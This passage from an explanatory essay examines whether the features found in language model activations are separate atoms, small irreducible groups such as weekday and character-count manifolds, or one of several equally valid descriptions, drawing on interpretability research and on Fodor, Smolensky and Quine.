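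Fodor and Jerrold Katz defended a theory of meaning parts in 1963, but Fodor later turned against such theories. He noted that philosophers had found few successful definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there was little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then combine them. Grindrod also discusses Fodor's residuum problem. Suppose the meaning of "red" is "coloured" plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours. If we take away "coloured", the remainder should also be a possible meaning. But anything it applied to would still have to be coloured. So either the remainder means nothing, or it already means "red" and "coloured" was redundant.

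In a network, subtracting a colour direction from the vector for "red" gives another vector. But if the model represents everything red as coloured, no input will produce that vector, so training doesn't favour any particular response to it in the later layers. Grindrod adds that latents vary in strength, and asks what it would mean to halve "royal" in "king". Perhaps a latent's strength indicates how certain or relevant a property is, in which case half of "royal" would make sense, but he leaves the problem open.

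The residuum problem doesn't favour holism over atomism. Fodor himself concluded that "red" has no parts and has its meaning independently of other concepts.

### Whether latents look like parts of meanings

Grindrod's main objection to the feature composition view is that latents are too specific and too varied in kind. He uses the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick* because it is an unusually clear example in the small model from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Only four latents were noticeably active on the word. The main one, at 45% of its maximum activation, was for forms of "grow". The others were for the ending "-ing", for words that tend to come before "me" or "I", and for verbs related to the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first latent is more or less the meaning of "grow", so the others have little to add.

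Grindrod then took a random sample of 25 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their labels include salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials, and several others are about computer code. The largest dictionaries have up to 34 million latents, far more than there are words, and their training favours specific latents over general ones. He concludes that words and latents belong to the same network, connected by similarity of meaning, and that latents are not more basic than words.

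Twenty-five latents is a small sample for this conclusion. If 11% of latents were basic parts of meanings, a random sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in twenty. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, 11% is more than 1,700, which could be plenty for a basic vocabulary.

Grindrod also sampled 25 latents from a Matryoshka dictionary, which is trained to rebuild activations from small groups of latents as well as from the full list. This should make the latents in the smallest group the more general ones, but the labels don't seem to follow that order. The smallest group includes a latent for error handling in a method of compiling code, and the group that should be most specialised includes one for the word "the".

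The labels may be wrong, because a language model wrote them. It described one of the latents for "growing" as being about physical effort, but Grindrod found that the text that activated this latent most strongly contained verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed". Even an accurate label only describes what activates a latent. To find out whether a latent is part of many meanings, researchers could remove it from the vectors of many words and check whether the words all lose the same aspect of meaning.

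Atomism remains an option if latents turn out not to be parts. Grindrod himself observes that a dictionary is a flat list with little information about how its entries are related, which suggests atomism more than a theory of parts.

### A space with no gaps

Grindrod's view requires a definite set of items, but latents are directions in a continuous space, and there is always another direction between any two. He worries that this gives an infinite number of features, too many for a network of connected items. He answers that most directions probably mean nothing. He doesn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose latents are close together in Claude 3 Sonnet.

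This is only an intuition, and it is weaker for some pairs. For example, a direction halfway between the neighbouring vectors for warmth and empathy would probably detect people who are both warm and empathetic.

Grindrod asks whether features are countable, but countability wouldn't be enough for the neighbour view. Fractions are countable, yet there is always another fraction between any two, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour. The neighbour view needs gaps between features, and Grindrod suggests that the space of meanings is at least partly discrete.

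The gaps in a finite dictionary depend on how many latents it has. If researchers train a dictionary ten times as large on the same model, the salt latent will probably have new nearest neighbours. On the neighbour view, its meaning has then changed even though the model hasn't. This brings back Fodor and Lepore's objection in a form that more training text won't answer. A holist could limit the comparison to latents that both dictionaries share, but would first need a way to identify them.

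### Coffee in a cup

A feature could also depend on others because the pattern that represents it changes with whatever accompanies it. The classic example comes from a debate about whether neural networks could explain human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks could do so only by implementing a language of thought, in which mental symbols combine much as words do. Such a language would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

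Smolensky (1988) replied with an example based on a suggestion by Pylyshyn. In it, one looks for a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee, which is a difference in means with one example on each side. If the network's units represent simple properties, this leaves hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid with curved sides and brown liquid touching porcelain, which is coffee as it appears in a cup. Repeating the subtraction with a can, a tree or a man instead of a cup gives a different pattern each time. Smolensky concluded that a family of similar patterns represents coffee, rather than a single pattern.

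The more the patterns have in common, the less serious this is for atomism. Suppose the pattern for coffee in container c is u + v_c, where u is the same for every container and v_c varies. If the v_c point in unrelated directions, the average pattern over many containers will be close to u. The concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues average out variation in this way. Smolensky himself thinks what the patterns share lets the network treat coffee much as it would if a single symbol represented it. But his example is imaginary, so we can't use it to estimate how large u is in a real network.

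In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) denies that the example shows any dependence on context. He argues that the pattern means "hot liquid, and burnt odour, and brown liquid touching porcelain", not "coffee", and that each of these parts means the same thing wherever it occurs. The network would need a further symbol to treat the liquid in a cup and the beans on a tree as the same stuff, and that symbol could be a representation of coffee that doesn't vary with context.

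Lormand's reply saves atomism by applying it to the individual units instead of to the representation of coffee. But the units have fixed meanings only because Smolensky gave them English descriptions to make the example easy to follow. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (von der Malsburg, 2023) criticizes both sides of the debate for labelling their symbols or neurons this way, and argues that in a real system the symbols or neurons would have to acquire meaning from their place in the whole.

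Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made a different objection in 1990. According to Hadley, it rests on the principle that a theory must explain why the laws of nature prevent a network from being able to think only one of the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. It isn't enough that a network can happen to think both. In a language of thought, the symbol for coffee is literally present whenever the symbol for a cup with coffee is, so it can affect what happens next. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that the parts of Smolensky's vectors aren't present in this sense, so they can't have such effects.

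Simple arithmetic provides a partial answer. If an activation vector h is the sum of a coffee part a and a remainder b, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, the result is

W·h = W·a + W·b

Each part makes its own contribution, although the network doesn't store the two separately. But h is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of vectors, and the same equation holds for all of them. A researcher who claims that the coffee part had a particular effect needs a reason to divide h into these two parts and not others.

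## The view that the unit is a small group of related features

If two parts of a vector are statistically independent, or never occur together, a researcher can study each by itself. Sometimes a vector can't be divided into parts like these, and according to the middle view, researchers then have to understand its parts as a group. Unlike holism, this view allows the group to be small. Someone who wants to know how a model represents the days of the week doesn't also need to know how it represents anger or French.

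### What makes a plane irreducible

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, turned this idea into a definition. They let a feature be a list of several numbers instead of one. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the list into parts a and b that pass at least one of two tests:

- Independence: knowing a reveals nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Latitude and longitude might come close.
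- Exclusion: a and b are never active together. Dog breeds would pass if each breed had its own axis, since a poodle isn't also a beagle.

A feature that fails both tests, however the axes are turned, is irreducible.

Seven days evenly spaced around a circle fail the independence test, because knowing a day's position along any axis narrows it to at most two possibilities. Real data never pass the exclusion test perfectly, so the researchers look for the narrow straight band that holds the most points. No line passes through more than two corners of a regular heptagon, so a narrow band holds at most two-sevenths of the days. By contrast, a narrow band around zero on the poodle axis holds nearly all dogs.

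The definition only considers axes at right angles, so atomists can still argue that the days are separate features. Suppose each day has its own direction in the plane, about 51 degrees from the next, and exactly one day is active at a time. These seven one-dimensional features produce the same seven points. Features in superposition normally overlap like this, so the circle alone can't show that the days form a unit.

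Parts can also depend on each other statistically and still make sense separately. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". In all but one model, they could predict an object's place on the celestial sphere from directions fitted to the other objects, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They believe this representation is the first known irreducible feature that curves in more than one dimension. The three coordinates of a point on a unit sphere are never independent, because their squares add up to one. Yet one of them measures how far north an object is, which is easy to understand alone.

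Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. The more important evidence is what models do with the circle.

### Moving a day around the circle

The researchers found the circle with feature dictionaries. A dictionary will tend to spread many latents around the circle, each close in direction to its neighbours, because training penalises active latents and using only two to span the plane would require both to be active for almost every day. The researchers grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in order. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral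 7B.

The researchers then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions right, out of 49 | Month questions right, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 small has clean circles but does about as well as guessing, so a model can evidently have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

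In the two larger models, the researchers changed the activation at the token that names the starting day or month. They moved its position on the circle to the point for another day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle still carried information about the day or month. In early layers, this changed the scores of the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

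So the circle does represent the day. But a model could use it only as a label, without rotating it to add days. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions with ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100), and it never gave a month. The model combines its two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25.

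This only partly counts against the middle view, because the model also represents the sum on circles, using its sine and cosine at several periods, including 5 and 10. A position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit of the sum, and both coordinates are needed to read it. The number circles could therefore be the units of this calculation even if the weekday circle is not. Steering with the number circles changed the answers, although the researchers had to enlarge them to ten times their normal size.

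### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the model represents the week as a continuous circle, the points between the days should mean something. Engels and colleagues saw hints of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) took the average activations for the seven days near the end of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a smooth curve through them. Moving the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday the most likely answer, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving them in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

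They conclude that good steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction. That may be good practical advice, but seven separate features would produce the same result, because the curve would still pass through the points for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday, and the straight line would still miss them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps in the same model. When they moved along the curve at layer 2 instead of near the output, the model's behaviour barely changed around each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by about a minute. A move of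 the same size outside the plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, but it stayed on the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven.

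Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the days as seven spokes. Seven one-dimensional features with overlapping directions would look much like this, so the weekday circle, the best-known example of the middle view, now fits atomism rather well. The step-like behaviour is weaker evidence than the rest because much of it came from the scores for the weekday names themselves. Days are also discrete, so a quantity with many close values would be a fairer test of the middle view.

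### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break. To do this, it counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit.

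The researchers found ten latents that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Each latent's activity rises and then falls, so a middling value fits two counts, one on each side of the peak. The activity of a neighbouring latent shows which count is right. Interpreting a feature's activity therefore depends on its neighbours in this case, but only on one or two of them.

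The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of its variance. When the researchers removed these dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. They also substituted the average activation for other counts in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, which changed whether the model broke the line.

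A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so it may seem odd that the model doesn't use a single direction. One problem would be resolution, since 150 points on a line must either crowd together or stretch over a very large range. The other would be the comparison with the line width. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, multiply two activation vectors by matrices and take a dot product. If the count i and the width k each had one direction, the result would be proportional to i·k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose that they are angles θ_i and θ_k on a circle. After a rotation by δ, the dot product is

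cos(θ_k − θ_i − δ)

This is largest when the width exceeds the count by the amount corresponding to δ. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but some heads do work this way, twisting the two curves until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

This is better evidence for the middle view than the weekday circle is, because the heads use the arrangement of the whole curve. A researcher could read the count from a single direction, but the model needs more than one to do this comparison.

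*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler comparison, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The numbers lie on a curve in this model too, but the model compares them using one direction for each. Replacing the positions along these two directions separately changed the answers nearly as often as replacing the whole plane that they span. Two separate directions are enough for this task because the model only needs the sign of the difference between the numbers, which a weighted sum can supply. Detecting that two numbers are a certain distance apart instead requires a response that peaks at that distance.

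The same curve can work as a whole in one operation and in parts in another. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a very small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. They divided each number's vector into a position along one direction, which increased with the number, and the remainder. At 40% of the relevant places in the sequence, replacing only the position changed how long the model kept selecting the number, but it changed which number the model reported at under 1%. Replacing the remainder changed the reported number at 92% and the selection at under 3%. Researchers who ask whether a curve is one feature may therefore need to specify the operation.

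### Latents that each cover a piece

A feature dictionary can rebuild every point on a curve from the same few latents, whose directions together span the curve, or it can give each latent a short stretch, as with the character count. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first capture and the second tiling. They first trained dictionaries on artificial activations made by adding up known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once, which was also the number of shapes in each activation. When fewer could be active, the shapes broke into fragments, and when more could be, large and redundant groups of latents shared each shape.

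They then trained five kinds of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to rebuild curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years from as few latents as possible. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the dictionaries had not captured the curves compactly. Individual latents behaved like local detectors, with different latents strongest near different days of the week. On the curve for years, some latents carried information about the decade and others responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years.

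Bhalla and colleagues warn that researchers who inspect such directions one at a time will find no meaning in them, or a false one. Their own examples suggest otherwise, since a latent for Monday or for years ending in 7 is easy to understand. But such a latent leaves out the order, such as Monday coming between Sunday and Tuesday. This matters if the network uses the order, as it does with the character count.

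To recover the order, a researcher has to know which latents belong together. Similarity of direction worked for the weekday circle but can fail. Latents that jointly span a plane may be at right angles, and latents for distant stretches of a curve may point in very different directions. The researchers compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity didn't separate the three groups, and neither did the ordinary correlation between the latents' strengths. The clearest separation came from how often one latent is active when another is, and from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each latent a value s_i of +1 when active and −1 when not, and fits

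p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active. J_ij measures the direct link between i and j, after allowing for all the other latents. It is positive for latents that work together to rebuild a curve, and negative for latents that divide the curve between them.

The test covered only nine latents, and negative links between rare latents are hard to detect. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in a thousand will both be active on only about one in a million, so it takes many millions of tokens to show that a pair coincides less often than chance. Still, the method recovered the temperature and colour groups without labels, and it found a new group that tracks measurement error in scientific text.

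### How correlated features could form the same circle

Atomists also have an explanation for why separate features would end up in calendar order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network trained on passages of Wikipedia, each represented by a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. The network had to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. Every word was a separate feature by design, and the task involved no calculations with dates. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, and "Christmas" lined up with December.

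A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the network has only a plane for the months. Let f_i be the strength of month i, measured from its average, and let the network read each month along its own direction w_i:

estimate of f_i = (w_i·w_i)·f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j)·f_j

The sum over the other months is interference. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. When correlations have this symmetry, the patterns that explain the variance are waves around the year, apart from one in which all the months rise and fall together. The slowest wave usually explains the most. A linear network makes the smallest error by keeping the patterns that explain the most variance, so if we set aside the one shared by all months, it gives month i the direction

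w_i = √(1/6)·(cos 30°i, sin 30°i)

These twelve directions form a circle, and the overlap between months i and j is cos(30°(i − j))/6. In a wintry passage where f_i = cos(30°i), with January as month 0, the estimate for January is exactly 1, of which 1/6 is signal and 5/6 is interference. The interference helps because the other months are evidence that the passage is about winter. However, the network underestimates January when it occurs without its neighbours.

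On this account, the circle comes from fitting twelve correlated features into too few dimensions, so it should fade when the network has more dimensions. This happened in a smaller test with twelve artificial features. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and all at right angles to one another when it had twelve.

Correlation can't explain every such shape. In the same paper, researchers trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the network still formed a map from which a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen (R² = 0.98). Removing the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only the coordinates left it at 93%. The network formed the map because the task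 required it. The character count is probably closer to this case, since a token never has two counts that could reinforce each other.

An experiment could use this difference to test whether the months form a unit. Researchers would replace every month name in the training text with a random one, then add calendar questions that cover each starting month and each interval equally often. Every pair of months would then occur together equally often, so correlation would not lead the network to form a circle. If a circle still appeared, persisted in wider models, and rotating it changed the answers, the months would be a unit in that calculation. If the circle appeared only with the original text and faded as models got wider, the atomist explanation would be right.

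Removing only the sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because the circle persisted when Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They prove that it should persist if an underlying variable controls which words occur together, as the season might for months. Not finding a circle would also be hard to interpret, because a model could answer the calendar questions by ordinary addition, as Llama 3.1 8B does.

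## The view that there is no single correct list of features

Whether the months form a unit may depend on which of the model's calculations a researcher wants to explain. Pluralists, who hold the fourth view, generalise this. They think there are several equally good ways to divide the same activations into features, and that no fact about the network makes one of them the correct one. On this view, a researcher can still isolate a feature, but only within a particular way of dividing the activations.

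### Red cubes and blue eggs

Suppose a small network has to name the object in an image, which is always a red cube, a red egg, a blue cube or a blue egg. At one layer, its activation vector is

h = c·w_c + s·w_s

where c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, s is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, and the two directions are at right angles. The next layer has one neuron for each name. The neuron for "red cube" computes ReLU(c + s − 1), which is 1 for a red cube and 0 for the other three objects. The other neurons work the same way.

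Researchers who test the network on twenty images could describe this layer in three ways.

| Description | Entries in the list | Entries active for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (colour and shape) | 2 | 2 |
| Whole objects | 4 | 1 |
| A table with one entry per image | 20 | 1 |

All three descriptions correctly predict the network's answer to every image. Changing the activations doesn't help choose between the first two. Moving c from −1 to +1 turns a blue cube into a red cube, but the same change can be described as swapping one object for another. Every other point in the plane can also be described either as a mixture of colour and shape or as a mixture of objects. The point w_s, for instance, is a cube with no colour, or half a red cube plus half a blue cube.

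Simplicity doesn't determine which list is correct either. The attribute list is shorter, and the difference grows quickly as attributes are added, since ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 kinds of object. But the object list has fewer active entries per image, and researchers train feature dictionaries to keep that number low. If the images also differ in small ways, such as how furry the object is, a large enough dictionary might even learn one latent per image, because that would reproduce every detail.

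Here the weights support both lists, so they don't show which one the network uses. If earlier layers compute colour and shape separately, their outputs lie along the attribute directions. But each neuron in the next layer responds to an object direction, such as w_c + w_s.

An atomist could say the attributes are the real features because the objects are made of them. This argument is less convincing for a larger model. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, and some later neurons respond to particular animals. The 50 attributes describe every activation perfectly. But a neuron that helps the model recall a fact about elephants would be described as responding to a combination of up to 50 attributes, which a researcher might not recognise as an elephant. Adding the animals to the list of features solves this problem, but it gives every animal two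 descriptions, one as a particular animal and one as a sum of attributes.

### What the strong feature hypothesis adds

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates several claims that researchers often treat as one. The weakest, which he considers well supported, is that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. A further assumption is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption are both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could check its safety by going through the list. Finding more directions supports only the weakest claim.

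It is hard to say what counts as a single meaning. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". He also imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Those six attributes describe it, but a larger dictionary could instead have a latent for each of the nine combinations, and a very large one could have a latent for every data point.

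Atomists can reply that only the English words are vague, and that a network either has a direction for greyhounds or doesn't. They still need a way to decide which directions count as features, because mixtures such as Olah's "car and cat" have directions too.

Smith suggests, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. The counter would have a clear role but wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so the texts that activate it wouldn't reveal what it was. Smith saw a milder case in some small language models, where certain latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested narrower meanings. The better label depends on whether we want to explain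 those sentences or the latent's strongest activations.

His other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without representing it anywhere specific. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because its search found better positions after it, even though no feature represents that reason. This is an argument against a complete list of features rather than a unique one, since a network could have only one correct list and still do things that the list doesn't explain.

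In a later review of the essay, Smith says that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, and that far fewer researchers now hold it. He thinks the idea of single meanings probably always failed because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This argument only applies to people who think that features understand things. An atomist who ties a latent's meaning to the text that activates it can attribute understanding to the whole model. Smith also offered the weekday circle as evidence against one-dimensional features, but later work has greatly weakened that example.

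### When the evidence fits several accounts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar argument about language. A translator hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is a natural translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine meant that there is no right translation, not that it is hard to discover. His argument assumes that only observable behaviour can determine meaning. Interpretability researchers can also inspect every weight and activation, so a pluralist has to show that more than one list of features fits equally well even with this extra evidence.

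Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple explanations of the same computation in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task without the rest, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

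They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. To test a match, they changed those neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even interventions inside the network didn't show which algorithm it used.

These counts probably overstate the problem. Many of the interpretations may differ only in details, and the whole network may not rely on a circuit just because that circuit can do the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also include a reason for leaving out the remaining components.

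It is also unclear what happens in larger models. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number fell, but adding more than four operations did not reduce it significantly further. Language models are much larger than these networks, but they also perform many more tasks.

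The choice of features is completely open if we allow any kind of description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Intervention tests of such a match are therefore informative only if the translation is restricted in some way. Researchers can require features to be directions, but they are then assuming linearity rather than discovering it.

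### Many steering vectors, one effect

Even a single direction can be hard to pin down, since the later layers may ignore part of a steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath make this precise with a linear approximation. Let o be the model's scores for every possible next token, and let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation vector. Steering with a vector v at strength α then gives

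o(h + α·v) ≈ o(h) + α·J·v

If J·u = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then J·(v + u) = J·v, so v + u has the same effect as v. Since u can be at right angles to v and as long as we like, v + u can point in a very different direction from v.

However, J changes from prompt to prompt, so v and v + u match on every prompt only if u never affects the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't directly check that such a u exists. Instead, they added random vectors at right angles to v in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention.

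But a vector at right angles to v can still affect the later layers. In another test, the random vectors were as long as v, and adding them changed the next-token scores by 54% to 84% as much as steering had in Llama, and by 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. A politeness classifier might not detect these changes.

A simpler argument doesn't need any ignored directions. Suppose we measure one trait, and its score rises fastest in the direction g. To a first approximation, adding αv to the activations changes the score by α·(g·v), so any two vectors with the same g·v have the same effect on it. A vector 60 degrees away from g works as well as one along g if it is twice as long. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, fixing g·v still leaves the vector free to vary in 4,095 dimensions, and each further independent measurement removes only one. A vector that makes a model's answers more truthful could therefore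 represent truth, or truth mixed with many things that nobody measured.

This doesn't establish pluralism, because the network might still use one direction for truth that steering experiments fail to single out. Another argument from Venkatesh and Kurapath comes closer. In a simple network, we can multiply a layer's activation vectors by any invertible matrix and change the next layer's weights to cancel it out. The new network behaves identically, but two features that were at right angles might now be 60 degrees apart. Behaviour therefore can't determine how much features overlap. An atomist can accept this too, since the two networks have different weights and each may have its own correct list.

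### Regions instead of directions

Pluralists can also point to candidate units other than directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose regions of activation space. A neuron with a ReLU is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other. The boundaries of all the later neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes, and within each polytope the rest of the network is a single linear function plus a constant. A direction has a consistent effect within one polytope but may have a different effect in another. For example, when the researchers scaled up an image classifier's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah, although the activation vector still pointed the same way.

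The evidence for polytopes is mixed. Polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But many changes of class occurred where boundaries were sparse, and some directions in GPT-2 small seemed to keep the same meaning across polytopes. There are also far too many polytopes to interpret individually, so researchers have to group them, which they can do in more than one way.

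Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use much broader regions. They describe an activation as the centre of a cluster plus an offset within ten dimensions specific to that cluster. Moving activations towards a cluster's centre usually steered text better than adding a dictionary latent, and in Gemma-2-2B it roughly doubled the median score. The method explicitly leaves open which ten axes to use for a cluster, since rotated axes fit the data equally well, so the researchers interpret the ten-dimensional space as a whole. They also choose the number of clusters. In Gemma, increasing this number from 1,000 to 32,000 raised the proportion of clusters for particular words and lowered the proportion for broad themes.

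### What could narrow the choice

Atomists can answer that a good list must also meet conditions such as sparsity. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for a sparse description to be unique. The spark of a list is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions with at most m active entries each. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which would mean the spark was at most 2m.

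Smith's coloured shapes show what this leaves open. Suppose that the six attributes have linearly independent directions, and that each combination is the sum of its two attributes. Descriptions in terms of the six attributes are then always unique. Among the nine combinations, the smallest dependent set has four members, because

red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square

So the spark is 4, which is enough for descriptions with one active entry, and this list never needs more than one. Both lists satisfy the condition, which guarantees a unique description only once someone has chosen the list.

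Some theorems do identify a single correct list. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a method can find the smallest suitable set of features, even when their number is unknown. The proof assumes that each data point contains only a few features and that features seldom occur together. Associated features, such as truth and plausibility, often violate the second assumption. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers also know little about whether the dictionaries they train meet such conditions.

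Better data could help separate concepts that a method mixes together. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concepts only up to a linear mixture, each of its steering vectors may change every concept. Separating them requires pairs of examples that differ in only one concept. Researchers can write such pairs for truth and plausibility, for instance.

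Evidence from inside the network can also rule out some interpretations. Lässig (2025, *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*) found that in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the pattern of connections can determine what a neuron represents. An input neuron's position in the image could also be inferred from the connections, with an R² of up to 0.844. Quine's translator had no evidence of this kind. But Lässig took neurons as the units, so the result helps to interpret given units rather than to choose them.

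Another possible test is whether features are stable across datasets. Scherbakov and colleagues' concept vectors pass this test when the same writers produce the stories. The test would count against a list with one entry per image, because that list changes with every new sample. It wouldn't help us choose between a list of attributes and a list of objects, because both would reappear in new images of cubes and eggs. Leask and colleagues have tested whether real dictionaries converge on one set of units.

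### Right or wrong for a purpose

Pluralists can still reject some descriptions. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic standard, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. They compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

On this standard, the best description of the cube and egg network depends on the task. Someone looking for errors could treat the four objects as separate cases and test each one. Someone who has never shown the network a red egg, but wants to predict its activation, needs the attributes, which give

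red egg = red cube + blue egg − blue cube

The table of twenty images is useful only to someone who cares about just those images. A list with entries for "heavy" and "light" would be useless for all of these tasks if weight had no effect on the activations.

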